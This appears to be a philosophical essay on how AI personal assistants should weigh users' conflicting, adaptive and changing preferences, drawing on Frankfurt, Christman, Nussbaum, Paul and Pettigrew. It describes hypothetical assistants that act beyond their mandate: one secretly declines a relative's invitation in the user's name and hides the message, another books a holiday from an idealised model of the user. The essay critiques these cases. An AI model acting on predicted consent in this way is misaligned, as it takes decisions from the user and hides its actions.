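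Suppose someone has $300 to last three months, each month's doer gets satisfaction equal to the square root of what he spends, and the planner adds up the results. If nothing restrains the first doer, he spends everything, and the total is about 17.3. Spending $100 a month would give 10 each month, or 30 in all. The planner can achieve this with a rule, such as locking the money in an account that pays out $100 a month. She can also leave the doers free to choose but make them feel guilty about spending. If enough guilt to hold them to $100 also reduces their satisfaction by a tenth, the total is 27. The rule does better here, but it would stop the person from spending more than $100 in the second month if the boiler broke.

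Shefrin and Thaler use the model to explain behaviour that otherwise looks foolish. For many years, Christmas clubs held people's savings until December and paid no interest, yet they were popular. Ordinary savings accounts paid interest but did less to stop people spending the money. The paper also compares the planner to the owner of a bank who has hired someone to approve loans. The owner can use a credit score to decide clear cases and leave the rest to the employee's judgment. A shopping assistant could work the same way, refusing large impulse purchases, letting small ones through and asking the user about the rest.

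An example from Shefrin and Thaler suggests that an assistant should not always side with the planner. They describe a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock and meat when he sits down to eat. This predictable change gives him no reason to buy the fish unless he also regards the afternoon preference as the right one. A diner who always orders too much because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen does regard his calmer judgment as the right one, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three.

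Whether a person's plans should override her other wants depends on how she herself views those wants, which is the starting point of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Sometimes the temptation is more worth acting on than the plan it interrupts. A man may plan to work every evening but "give in" and have dinner with his children, and an assistant that treated the dinner as a lapse would be favoring the wrong want. The philosopher Agnes Callard traces weakness of will to a clash between two ways of valuing things, which describes this man better than a contest between foresight and impulse does.

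The model also wouldn't settle what to do about Ruth's evening. Her career and her family are both long-term concerns, so both belong to the planner, who must already know how to weigh them. *V* contains those weights from the start, which is reasonable in a theory of saving, but Ruth's assistant doesn't have *V*.

### Stripping the mistakes out of choices

Perhaps her past choices could supply the weights, once someone had removed the mistakes. Many behavioural economists take this approach to people whose choices conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In the version they attribute to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", the preferences that count are those a person would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

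Infante and colleagues discuss how a doctor might choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments contradict one another. Bleichrodt and two co-authors propose fitting the answers with a model that includes common distortions, such as giving losses extra weight. The doctor then sets the distortions to zero and uses the corrected model to choose. An assistant's developer could do the same with a user's purchase history.

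Sometimes the mistake is obvious. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and Ruth is on the more expensive tariff because the price list confused her, she would clearly rather pay less. Most conflicts are harder to resolve. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers picked a free snack to eat a week later, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't establish whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake.

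Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, whose decisions are distorted by a faulty psychological shell. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows all the facts about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit. If they don't determine which is better for him overall, he makes no reasoning error by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. Removing Joe's limitations may therefore leave his inconsistency in place.

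Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, gives the best reply. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how a person formed her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. Her purified preferences can then be the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. For example, a woman is inconsistent if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and still intends to have cake. We can resolve the inconsistency by changing her intention to have cake, without having to find a hidden reasoner inside her.

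But she would be just as consistent if she kept wanting the cake and gave up the intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Beck would break such ties with general evidence about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. That is sensible, but the assistant is then relying on a view about what is good for people in general, and purification was supposed to work from what this woman wants.

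The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why such ties may be common. She grants that rationality requires people to have precise and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that a vague or undecided person already has one particular set of them, because she could often become consistent in several ways and nothing in her present attitudes selects one. Thoma's example suits an assistant that searches for flats:

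| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose someone chooses between homes by counting their advantages. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Her preferences form a cycle, so if an agent charged a fee for every switch, she could go on paying forever. She has good reason to settle on a ranking, but until she does, there may be no true ranking for the assistant to discover.

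Beck answers the charge about the hidden agent, but Thoma's argument also counts against his version. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice called regularisation. A professional may remove inconsistencies from a client's answers so that a decision model can use them, as long as she doesn't claim that the client held the resulting preferences all along. An assistant that followed this advice would present its ranking of flats as a working assumption for the user to correct, rather than claim to have found out what she really wants.

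### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers go further than removing inconsistencies and ask what a person would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned well. Peter Railton argued in an influential 1986 paper that a person's good depends on what this improved version of her would want her actual self to want, which can differ from what the improved version would want for herself. An Alice with perfect willpower would have no use for an assistant that refuses burgers, but she might well advise the real Alice to have one.

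Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, developed a related idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a future AI. LessWrong's wiki entry of the same name illustrates it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and picks box A, but you know it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew what you know, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and then look for the desires on which those predictions converge.

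Even for one person, these conditions can lead to different choices. If Alice knew more, she might realize that one burger would barely affect her health, and order it. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she might have the salad. If she had grown up further together with her friends, she might share their fondness for burgers on Fridays. A designer who combines the conditions has to decide how much of each to apply, and that decision can determine whether Alice gets the burger or the salad.

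A deeper worry is that full information would make the idealised Ruth a very different person. To compare the lives open to her, she would need to know what it is like to run the firm, to stay at home with her children and to live in a convent. The actual Ruth could fairly ask why such a person's wishes should decide how she spends her evening. Connie Rosati raised a worry of this kind in 1995, and Thoma places her paper in a debate about whether idealised desires are still subjective enough to count as the person's own. Railton's account helps a little, because the informed Ruth only gives advice about the actual Ruth's life. But an adviser who knew what many richer lives were like might think a promotion at an accountancy firm too trivial to advise on.

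David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether a single point of view could take in all those lives. Never having known anything else may be part of what a whole life in a convent is like, and someone who remembers running a firm cannot experience that. The informed Ruth could try the lives one after another, but the order might change her verdict. She could forget each life before starting the next, but then she would have to compare them from reports. These methods might produce different advice, and we could not settle the choice by asking an idealised Ruth, because we would first need a method for idealising her.

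Kulveit and Hadshar think extrapolated volition at least tries to solve the right problem, but is far from something engineers could turn into a training objective. Micah Carroll, whose work supplied the example of Alice, commented under their post that aligning to meta-preferences seems more viable to him than making extrapolation safe, though he expects the meta-preference approach to eventually run into the same conceptual limits as aligning to preferences.

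The assistant that booked the horrible holiday acted on what an idealised user would want after years of reflection. Opening box B for Fred also relies on idealising him, but it is much safer because the idealisation adds only one fact, and Fred can confirm the result as soon as he sees the diamond. The holidaymaker has no comparable way to check a conclusion drawn from years of simulated thought. If the assistant can reach Fred, it can just tell him where the diamond is.

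The assistant can do the same for Ruth. Suppose it tells her that the partner who will review the audit is away until Monday, and she decides that staying late is now worth only 2 to her career. Her strongest wants then favour going home, and so does the sum, which is now −10. Only the rule against harming any part would still favour staying, and only if staying late was already on her calendar.

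## Deciding what respect for autonomy requires

Ruth's aunt writes to invite her to lunch on a Sunday in June. The assistant that manages Ruth's calendar correctly predicts that she would decline, so it sends a warm refusal in her name and files the message away. Ruth gets the free Sunday she would have chosen, but she didn't make the decision herself because she never heard about the invitation.

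The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares an autonomous person to a region that claims the right to govern itself. A person who claims this right over part of her life denies that anyone else may exercise power there unless she authorises it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but they disagree about why, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on what the assistant did.

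### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in a 1971 essay that Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt describes two drug addicts. One hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He can therefore truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The other addict may also feel torn, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, someone who can reason well about how to get what he wants but never asks whether his desires are worth having.

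An assistant that acts on whichever of Ruth's desires is strongest treats her as what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires move her. Suppose she would decline the lunch out of a laziness she is ashamed of. An assistant that declines for her predicts her choice correctly but acts on a desire she disowns. If she would instead decline because she keeps Sundays for her children and is glad to be someone who does, Frankfurt's account gives no reason to object to the assistant declining for her.

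Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about dementia) developed a similar account. He added the condition that nobody has manipulated the person's reflection on her desires.

Watson objected that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict between desires doesn't explain why it should win. Someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, and if a third-order desire has to settle the matter, a fourth may be needed to back it. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. Watson thought it was arbitrary to simply stop the series there.

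In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters (2016) traces Frankfurt's later attempts to answer him. Frankfurt argued that a person can stop reflecting on a desire when she finds no conflict and expects none. Her decision to stop is no more arbitrary than that of someone who adds up a column of figures and stops checking once she has no reason to expect a different total. In 1992 he called this state satisfaction, meaning that nothing in her inclines her to change her condition.

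The comparison with arithmetic explains why a person may stop checking, but a repeated check is useful only if it could reveal an error. If someone has turned Ruth against her aunt, Ruth can examine her feelings ten times and get the same result. Satisfaction is even easier to achieve, since exhaustion alone may leave a person with no inclination to change. Peeters also considers satisfaction too weak, and thinks it conflicts with Frankfurt's own view that being a person is something active.

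Watson looks instead at what a person values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. He also warns that guilt can be a poor guide to them. A person may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family only because of her upbringing, even though she thinks she ought to go. So an assistant couldn't infer from Ruth's guilt about missing family lunches that she valued attending them.

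### How the desire arose

Suppose that Ruth's husband has spent two years falsely telling her that her aunt mocks her behind her back. Ruth no longer wants to see her aunt, and she endorses that wish completely. Her refusal meets Frankfurt's conditions, because they don't depend on where a desire came from. He accepts this consequence in a footnote about an addict who is happy with his addiction. Even if somebody else deliberately made him an addict, Frankfurt thinks both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

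Watson sees a gap in accounts of autonomy based on second-order volitions, because the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well even though the state conditioned them from birth. Watson admits that the same objection applies to his own account, since the state could have conditioned their values too.

John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore look at a desire's history. In Christman's early version, a desire is Ruth's own if she did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. She must also have been able to reflect on that process without self-deception or outside interference. Mele asks whether the process that produced the desire bypassed a person's ability to assess and control her own attitudes. In one of his examples, a dean has a relaxed philosopher brainwashed overnight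 so that she acquires the values of her most industrious colleague. The philosopher now shares her colleague's values, but only the colleague developed them through her own efforts.

On both views, the husband's lies count against the refusal. Ruth would be appalled to learn how she came to dislike her aunt. If she had instead grown bored over a dozen long lunches, the assistant could rightly decline on her behalf.

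This test can be too strict. A woman may condemn her father's harshness and still regard the discipline she learned from him as her own. Christman's later version handles this case better, because it depends on whether she would feel alienated from the trait once she knew its history. The test can also be too lenient. A girl whose parents teach her that obedience is a woman's chief virtue may grow up to approve of that teaching, because it gave her the standard she uses to judge it.

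### Self-trust and power

Stoljar (2024) recounts in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that early feminist writers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because they thought it presupposed a "masculinist" picture of persons. Later writers kept the ideal and asked what relationships it depends on. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected much of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal that other people can stop someone from governing herself by preventing her from developing self-respect and trust in her own judgment. If Ruth would decline because she assumes that nobody could really want her company, she may reason flawlessly and still lack a point of view of her own.

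Some accounts go further and restrict what an autonomous person can value. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts them with accounts that allow any value the person accepts on her own. On the stricter accounts, values that clearly damage a person's own fulfilment can be a sign that she lacks autonomy.

According to Marina Oshana, a person is autonomous only if their circumstances actually give them power over the important matters in their life, whatever they think of those circumstances. A contented slave who chose his slavery fails this condition because another person can decide what happens to him. Ruth fails it in one part of her life if her husband decides which relatives she may visit. She may also fail it if her assistant answers her family without her knowledge and she has no way to find out.

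The table applies these accounts to the aunt's invitation. In every row, the assistant predicts correctly that Ruth would decline.

| Account | Permits the refusal if | Forbids the refusal if | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Ruth wants her wish for a quiet Sunday to decide the matter | She would decline from a laziness she disowns | It approves a wish that her husband produced by lying |
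| History (Christman, Mele) | Her coolness came from years of dull lunches | Her coolness came from her husband's lies | It can approve a wish rooted in an upbringing she has never learned to question |
| Self-trust (Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection) | She trusts her own judgment about her family | She assumes that her company is worthless | It can disqualify a shy person's perfectly reasonable refusal |
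| Actual power (Oshana) | She can see and reverse the refusal, and is free to visit | Her husband controls her visits, or the assistant hides the refusal | It denies autonomy to a nun who thoughtfully vowed obedience |

Endorsement, history and self-trust are conditions on Ruth's wish, so if her wish meets them, they give no reason to object to a refusal she never hears about. Oshana's condition is the only one in the table that makes the secrecy itself a problem. Oshana would probably accept that the nun is not autonomous, but it is hard to believe that someone who chose her vow with care, and would choose it again, has lost her autonomy in the way a prisoner has.

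A designer doesn't have to choose between the accounts. They identify different warning signs, but an assistant can usually respond to any of them by showing Ruth the message. It is also much easier for a developer to make refusals visible than to find out whether a user's husband has been lying to her.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what a person can get. The shift relieves the person's frustration, but she doesn't intend it. Elster distinguishes this from a deliberate change of taste, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to love swimming.

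Ruth could be in the fox's position. Suppose her husband never lied about her aunt but sulked for days after every visit, so she stopped going. She now says, sincerely, that the lunches were always dull. If the assistant keeps declining her aunt's invitations for her, the aunt will eventually stop asking, and Ruth will lose a relative who might have helped her. The assistant will have helped entrench the deprivation that produced her preference. If it instead accepts an invitation for her own good, that is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices without her agreement in order to benefit her.

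Martha Nussbaum emphasises the danger of serving such preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences can't show that people are being treated justly. She proposes a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, that every society should secure for its members. But she wants each person to decide whether to use them, so someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

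Serene Khader is more worried about insulting people by overriding them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. She counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that hinder that flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved. On this view, Ruth may have made a reasonable bargain, giving up the lunches to keep the peace while her children are small. An assistant that treated her as brainwashed would misunderstand her, and could put her in danger if her husband reads her messages.

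Khader is more convincing about how to treat Ruth, and Nussbaum about what to conclude from her contentment. An assistant can act on both points, because a preference can deserve respect without being good evidence that the person has what she needs.

Elster's fox also suggests that an assistant can tell a user when an option she had given up on becomes available. Suppose a wheelchair user lost interest in concerts because the local hall had only stairs, and her assistant learned to filter concerts out. The hall has now installed a lift. If the assistant mentions the lift once, she can decide whether she still prefers her records. John Stuart Mill thought that we may even seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Mentioning the lift is far milder and leaves the decision to her.

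No such message would solve Ruth's problem, because the assistant can't stop her husband sulking, but it can show her the invitation. If she has told it to refuse anything from her family and never to show her the messages, though, showing her even this one would override her instruction. It would be better for the assistant to obey and keep a list of the refusals that she can open whenever she likes. The list won't help if she never opens it, and I don't think any rule for assistants removes the dilemma completely.

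### Getting the result and doing the choosing

Respect for autonomy might protect Ruth's interest in having the Sunday she would have chosen, or her interest in choosing it herself. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, examines how people can get one of these without the other when they hand tasks over to software. One of his worries is that an assistant can break the connection between what a person chooses and what happens around her. He imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it on an automatic cycle. He can hardly take credit for the clean floor, though he can for buying the robot.

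In that case the lost link matters little, because people mainly want the floor to be clean. Danaher is equally happy that his bank now sorts his spending and suggests a budget, since he found the task boring, did it badly, and saves more money now. He thinks the important question is whether people value a task for its result or because a person does it consciously. People split a restaurant bill to get the right amounts. But if someone's partner says "I love you", a text message saying it back hours later might not be good enough.

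Danaher takes this idea from Evan Selinger, who criticised apps that send affectionate messages on a schedule. Selinger thinks they are deceptive, and Danaher largely disagrees. Someone who dictates three loving messages on Monday for delivery during the week may mean every word. Selinger's stronger objection is that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, whereas a text confirming a safe arrival matters because of the information it gives.

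If Ruth's aunt is counting chairs for forty guests, she needs a yes or a no. But if she is writing for the first time since a quarrel at a funeral, she wants to know that Ruth read the letter and thought about it. A warm refusal from the assistant would then falsely suggest that Ruth had done so, even though Ruth would also have declined.

People often answer without thinking, which is a difficulty for anyone who objects to the assistant here. Danaher asks why a reflex inside someone's head should be better than an automatic reply from a machine. Ruth might have typed "Sorry, busy that day!" herself while waiting for a lift. Danaher considers several answers, including that people have more control over their own habits, but none fully satisfies him. Still, Ruth's careless reply differs from the assistant's in a way that seems important, because she would know she had sent it, and could feel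 bad about it on the way home and ring her aunt.

Danaher also tests assistants against Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy. A person must choose for reasons she can understand, from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and without coercion or manipulation. Danaher is not very worried that assistants will undermine these conditions. He argues that a person who follows a recommendation she doesn't understand may still have good reasons for relying on the system, and that a filter can help someone choose among thousands of films. He worries most about manipulation by companies with their own commercial aims, though he points out that churches and states have shaped people's choices for centuries.

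His reassurance applies better to assistants that recommend than to those that act for the user. He mostly assumes that the person still chooses from the options the software offers. Ruth's invitation offered two options, too few to overwhelm her, but the assistant removed both before she saw them, leaving her nothing to choose from.

### An assistant inside the family

A refusal also changes the relationship between Ruth and her aunt, which matters more if relationships help make Ruth who she is. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) defend a relational view of the self, on which people continually form their preferences and identities through dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and the technologies around them.

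Schiller and colleagues describe an assistant as acting within the user's "contextual sphere", meaning the surroundings, conversations and relationships from which she acts. A human secretary who answers letters for her employer still has her own life and point of view, whereas the assistant has no such separate position. Its replies become part of Ruth's dealings with her family, and her aunt will respond to them as if they came from Ruth.

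They also point out that assistants save time by removing intermediate steps. If an assistant can tell its user when to leave for a meeting, he doesn't need to open his email to find the address, and he avoids some distractions. But he may also miss something useful that he wasn't looking for. If Ruth had declined the lunch herself, she would have read that her aunt was having a hip operation in May, and she might have sent flowers. The assistant correctly predicted that she would decline, but it did nothing about the other things she would have done after reading the message.

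Gabriel and colleagues' definition requires an assistant to act in line with its user's expectations. Schiller and colleagues interpret this to mean that the user should recognise its actions as ones she would or could have taken herself. The refusal passes that test, and so would the next fifty. But Schiller and colleagues, who take a relational view, also warn of an "essentialist self 2.0", a static version of a person that forms when a system keeps feeding her existing preferences back to her. After fifty refusals, Ruth may have become someone who doesn't see her family, without ever deciding to. They also describe the opposite danger, in which a system exploits how changeable people are to keep them engaged.

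These are philosophical warnings, and Schiller and colleagues don't claim to have measured either effect. Their concern about ownership is easier to assess. They ask whether a person can fully own an action that an assistant predicted and carried out, or whether she will blame the assistant when the action goes wrong. If her aunt is hurt, Ruth can truthfully say she never saw the invitation. That would be a weaker excuse if she had told the assistant to handle all such messages, because the refusal would then follow from a decision she remembers making.

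They are less persuasive when they suggest that better prediction itself reduces a person's freedom by taking away uncertainty. An old friend may know exactly what Ruth will order in a restaurant, and she is no less free to order it. Her freedom is at risk when someone acts on the prediction in her place.

### Whether perfect prediction could replace consent

If the assistant's predictions about Ruth were never wrong, asking her would seem to waste her time. Danaher quotes the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges because they are limited in number and best saved for decisive moments, which a lunch invitation probably is not.

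For the claim to hold, the assistant must predict that Ruth would give it permission to decline if it asked her. The claim is clearly false if the assistant predicts only what a person would do. It could predict with certainty that Frankfurt's unwilling addict will buy the drug tonight, but he would still have every right to be furious if it ordered the drug for him.

Even then, a prediction of consent is a belief about Ruth, whereas consent is an act by which she changes what others may do. If a neighbour takes her car because he knows she would have lent it to him, he has still taken it without permission. She might laugh about it because little was at stake, but she would mind more if he had sold the car, even at the price she would have accepted.

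A defender could say that Ruth's annoyance is just another preference, and that a better assistant would count her wish to be asked along with her wish for a free Sunday, and ask whenever she cared enough. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Wright criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system tries to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. The more uncertain the system is, the more reason it has to seek guidance. A system with perfect knowledge of Ruth would therefore have no reason to seek hers, except where she happened to enjoy being asked.

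Wright describes a patient who needs a treatment and knows it would be good for him overall, but refuses it because he is afraid of the pain. A system that satisfies preferences might conclude that he really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate him into having it. If he strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the system would not manipulate him, but Wright thinks it would still treat him like a child who won't take her medicine. It would help him overcome his fear so that he took the treatment, and would value his choice only as a means to that end. Wright thinks the system should respect the patient's refusal first and then help him with his fear, in line with Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends.

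Someone who thinks that only well-being matters will reject Kant's principle, and Wright's short paper won't persuade him otherwise. But he would still have to explain why we object when a surgeon operates on a conscious patient without asking, even if the patient would have said yes. The usual answer is that surgeons make mistakes, but most people would think this surgeon had wronged the patient even though the example assumes she made no mistake.

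We rely on predicted consent when we can't ask. Doctors treat an unconscious stranger on the assumption that he would agree. Similarly, if Ruth were on a long flight and her aunt needed an answer within the hour, the assistant could reasonably decline for Ruth and tell her when she landed. That practice supports asking whenever possible.

Ruth can keep control without approving every message. She could tell the assistant to decline all Sunday invitations in June and to send her a list of them every Friday. Frankfurt writes that a person can feel a lack of freedom when her will agrees with her second-order volitions only by "a happy chance", and not through her own doing. Something similar is true of actions, which helps to explain why Ruth's instruction is better than a lucky guess by the assistant. Under her instruction, the free Sunday would be partly her own doing, even though the assistant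 wrote the refusals. The assistant would still need to predict, for example, whether she meant a christening to count as an invitation, but it would be interpreting a permission she had given.

No actual assistant predicts anyone perfectly. Suppose Ruth's assistant is right 98% of the time and declines 150 invitations a year without telling her. She would miss about three that she wanted to accept, and she would have no way of knowing which. The assistant wouldn't find out either, because it would receive no complaints. If its developer counted silence as approval, the developer would record those three mistakes as successes.

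## Choosing for a person who will come to want other things

Ruth's firm offers to make her a partner. She would work most weekends and be responsible for forty people, and she doesn't much want the job. But she has watched colleagues accept the same offer without enthusiasm and, within a few years, come to hate the idea of giving it up. Even an assistant that could predict her preferences perfectly couldn't decide for her from those predictions alone, because she now thinks the partnership is not worth taking but would be glad she took it once she had become a partner.

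The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices big decisions, and Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives adopting a child and emigrating as examples. On her account, a big decision changes what people care about most and can't be undone. They know this when they decide, and they remain aware of the life they could have had instead. Ullmann-Margalit described a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She doubted that the usual theory of rational choice could settle whether to judge the decision by his old standards or his new ones.

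She also noticed that people drift into new lives in small steps. Falling in love often happens this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them is transformative. An assistant can make drifting easier. Ruth approves a client dinner, then a weekend course, then a childminder on Thursdays, and after two years she is living a partner's life without having asked herself whether she wants it. The assistant can see her whole calendar, so it could point out the drift while she can still turn back.

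### What nobody can know beforehand

*Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) introduces the argument of Paul's 2014 book with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire, tonight or never. A friend who accepted admits that drinking blood had seemed disgusting, but says that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire before becoming one.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes one of her core preferences. A transformative experience is both, and Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. Suppose a childless woman tries to decide whether to have a child by comparing what her life would be like with and without one. She knows the childless life well, but she has never felt the bond between a parent and her own child. Descriptions can't give her that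 feeling, just as they can't convey light blue to someone who has never seen a colour. So she can't value life as a parent based on what it is like to live it. She also can't assume that she will still have her present preferences once she is a parent.

This argument applies only to people who base their decision on what the new life would be like. A woman who has a child because she thinks it is her duty doesn't need to know what being a mother will be like. Ruth's case is also milder, because she has led teams and worked weekends before. But Paul says becoming a lawyer can be transformative, so a consuming job can be too.

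Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this ignores everything else that matters about the choice, and that someone could just as well decide on moral or aesthetic grounds alone. Ruth has three people's lives to arrange, so curiosity does seem too small a part of her decision to settle it.

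### Other people's verdicts

An assistant might know how thousands of people similar to the user rated the outcome. Pettigrew, who had spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child, shows how someone in his position could use such figures. In his invented example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Weighting each value by its share gives an average of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, he should not adopt. He only needs to know how much he is likely to value parenthood, not what it feels like.

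The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that people more like him may have answered quite differently. Unless he can rule this out, she argues, his probabilities don't amount to knowledge, and he can't base such a serious decision on them. Pettigrew replies that the probabilities can include this doubt. Suppose the man thinks he is equally likely to resemble parents in general or a calmer group. In the calmer group, 20% say 10, 70% say 3 and 10% say −12. That group averages 2.9 and parents in general average −0.8, so his expected value is 1.05, and adopting now looks worthwhile. An assistant with good records could reduce this uncertainty, but its advice would still depend heavily on the comparison group it used.

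Paul would object to relying on statistics even if they were perfect. In a passage from her 2014 book that Pettigrew quotes, she warns that we would "face a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" and would no longer own our decisions. Pettigrew answers that he uses the statistics as evidence about his own values and doesn't let the majority decide what is right. He seems correct, because a patient who learns that most people with her allergy react badly to a drug can take that into account without letting them decide for her.

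Paul's worry is stronger when the assistant makes the choice. Pettigrew observes that her objection is about how a person deliberates, and that someone can pick the best option without deliberating well. For example, a man might take an umbrella on a wet day only because Mary Poppins would. If an assistant accepted the partnership based on excellent statistics, it might pick the best option too, but Ruth would have done none of the deliberating.

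The Dracula story also raises a problem about the evidence. Paul wonders whether Dracula's bite twists people's desires, which could explain why everyone he has bitten recommends it. Similarly, satisfaction figures come from people whom the experience has already changed. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But she will probably love the child she conceives now so much that she will prefer having had him to having had any other child. An assistant that considered only her later preference would find no reason for her to wait.

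In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the same difficulty for governments that steer citizens into such experiences. The citizens may approve afterwards, but only because their values have changed. So Ruth can learn from good statistics that she would probably be glad to be a partner, but not how much that gladness should count today.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes that Ruth decide as if she were choosing for a group made up of her selves at different times. She works out how much each self who would live with an option values it, then scores the option by the weighted average. She doesn't average their beliefs, because her present beliefs should already reflect what she has learned.

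Suppose Ruth ignores her past selves for now, and the scores are as follows.

| | Present Ruth | Ruth after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the partnership | 2 | 9 |
| Stay as she is | 6 | 6 |

If *w* is the weight given to her present self, the partnership scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 9 − 7*w*. Staying scores 6 whatever the weight. The partnership therefore scores higher only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

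The 9 is only a forecast. If Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the job won't change her and she will still rate it 2, her expected later rating is 6.9. The partnership then scores higher only if her present self has less than about 18% of the weight.

The table omits the partner's opinion of staying, since that partner will never exist if Ruth stays. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) defends a similar exclusion. He considers a man who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that when we judge a life, we should ignore what the person would think of it if he never lived it. The man can still ask how he would feel about each life while living it. He might be fairly contented as a husband, though he would slightly rather be single, and miserable as a bachelor.

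Suppose a man would rate marriage 7 and single life 8 if he married, but marriage 5 and single life 4 if he didn't. If we compare the rating he would give marriage once married with the rating he would give single life if he stayed single, marriage is better by 7 to 4. Yet as a husband he would prefer to be single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* warns that we may fall into incoherence if we let desires determine what is good for someone and preferences determine what is better for him. An assistant that reported only the 7 and the 4 would hide that he would regret marrying.

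Pettigrew also accepts that his method can give different advice about the same choice when someone describes the possible outcomes in more detail. He proposes adding detail until nothing further would matter to any of the selves. An assistant helping Ruth would therefore have to consider things she doesn't yet care about, such as whether partners choose their own clients.

### Who sets the weight

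A small change in the weight can reverse the result. If present Ruth has half the weight, the partnership scores 5.5 and she stays, but if she has 40%, it scores 6.2 and she takes it.

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how a person sets these weights, though he thinks she may favour the selves she is most closely connected to. In his article for Open for Debate, he says she owes her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, but may give her present self a bit more. This leaves what he calls "a lot of wiggle room". If Ruth gave equal weight to this year and each of nine years as a partner, which would look impartial, her present view would have only a tenth of the weight and the partnership would score 8.3. That rule would select almost any life that people grow to love. Pettigrew denies that reason requires equal weights, partly because they could alienate a person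 from her own decision.

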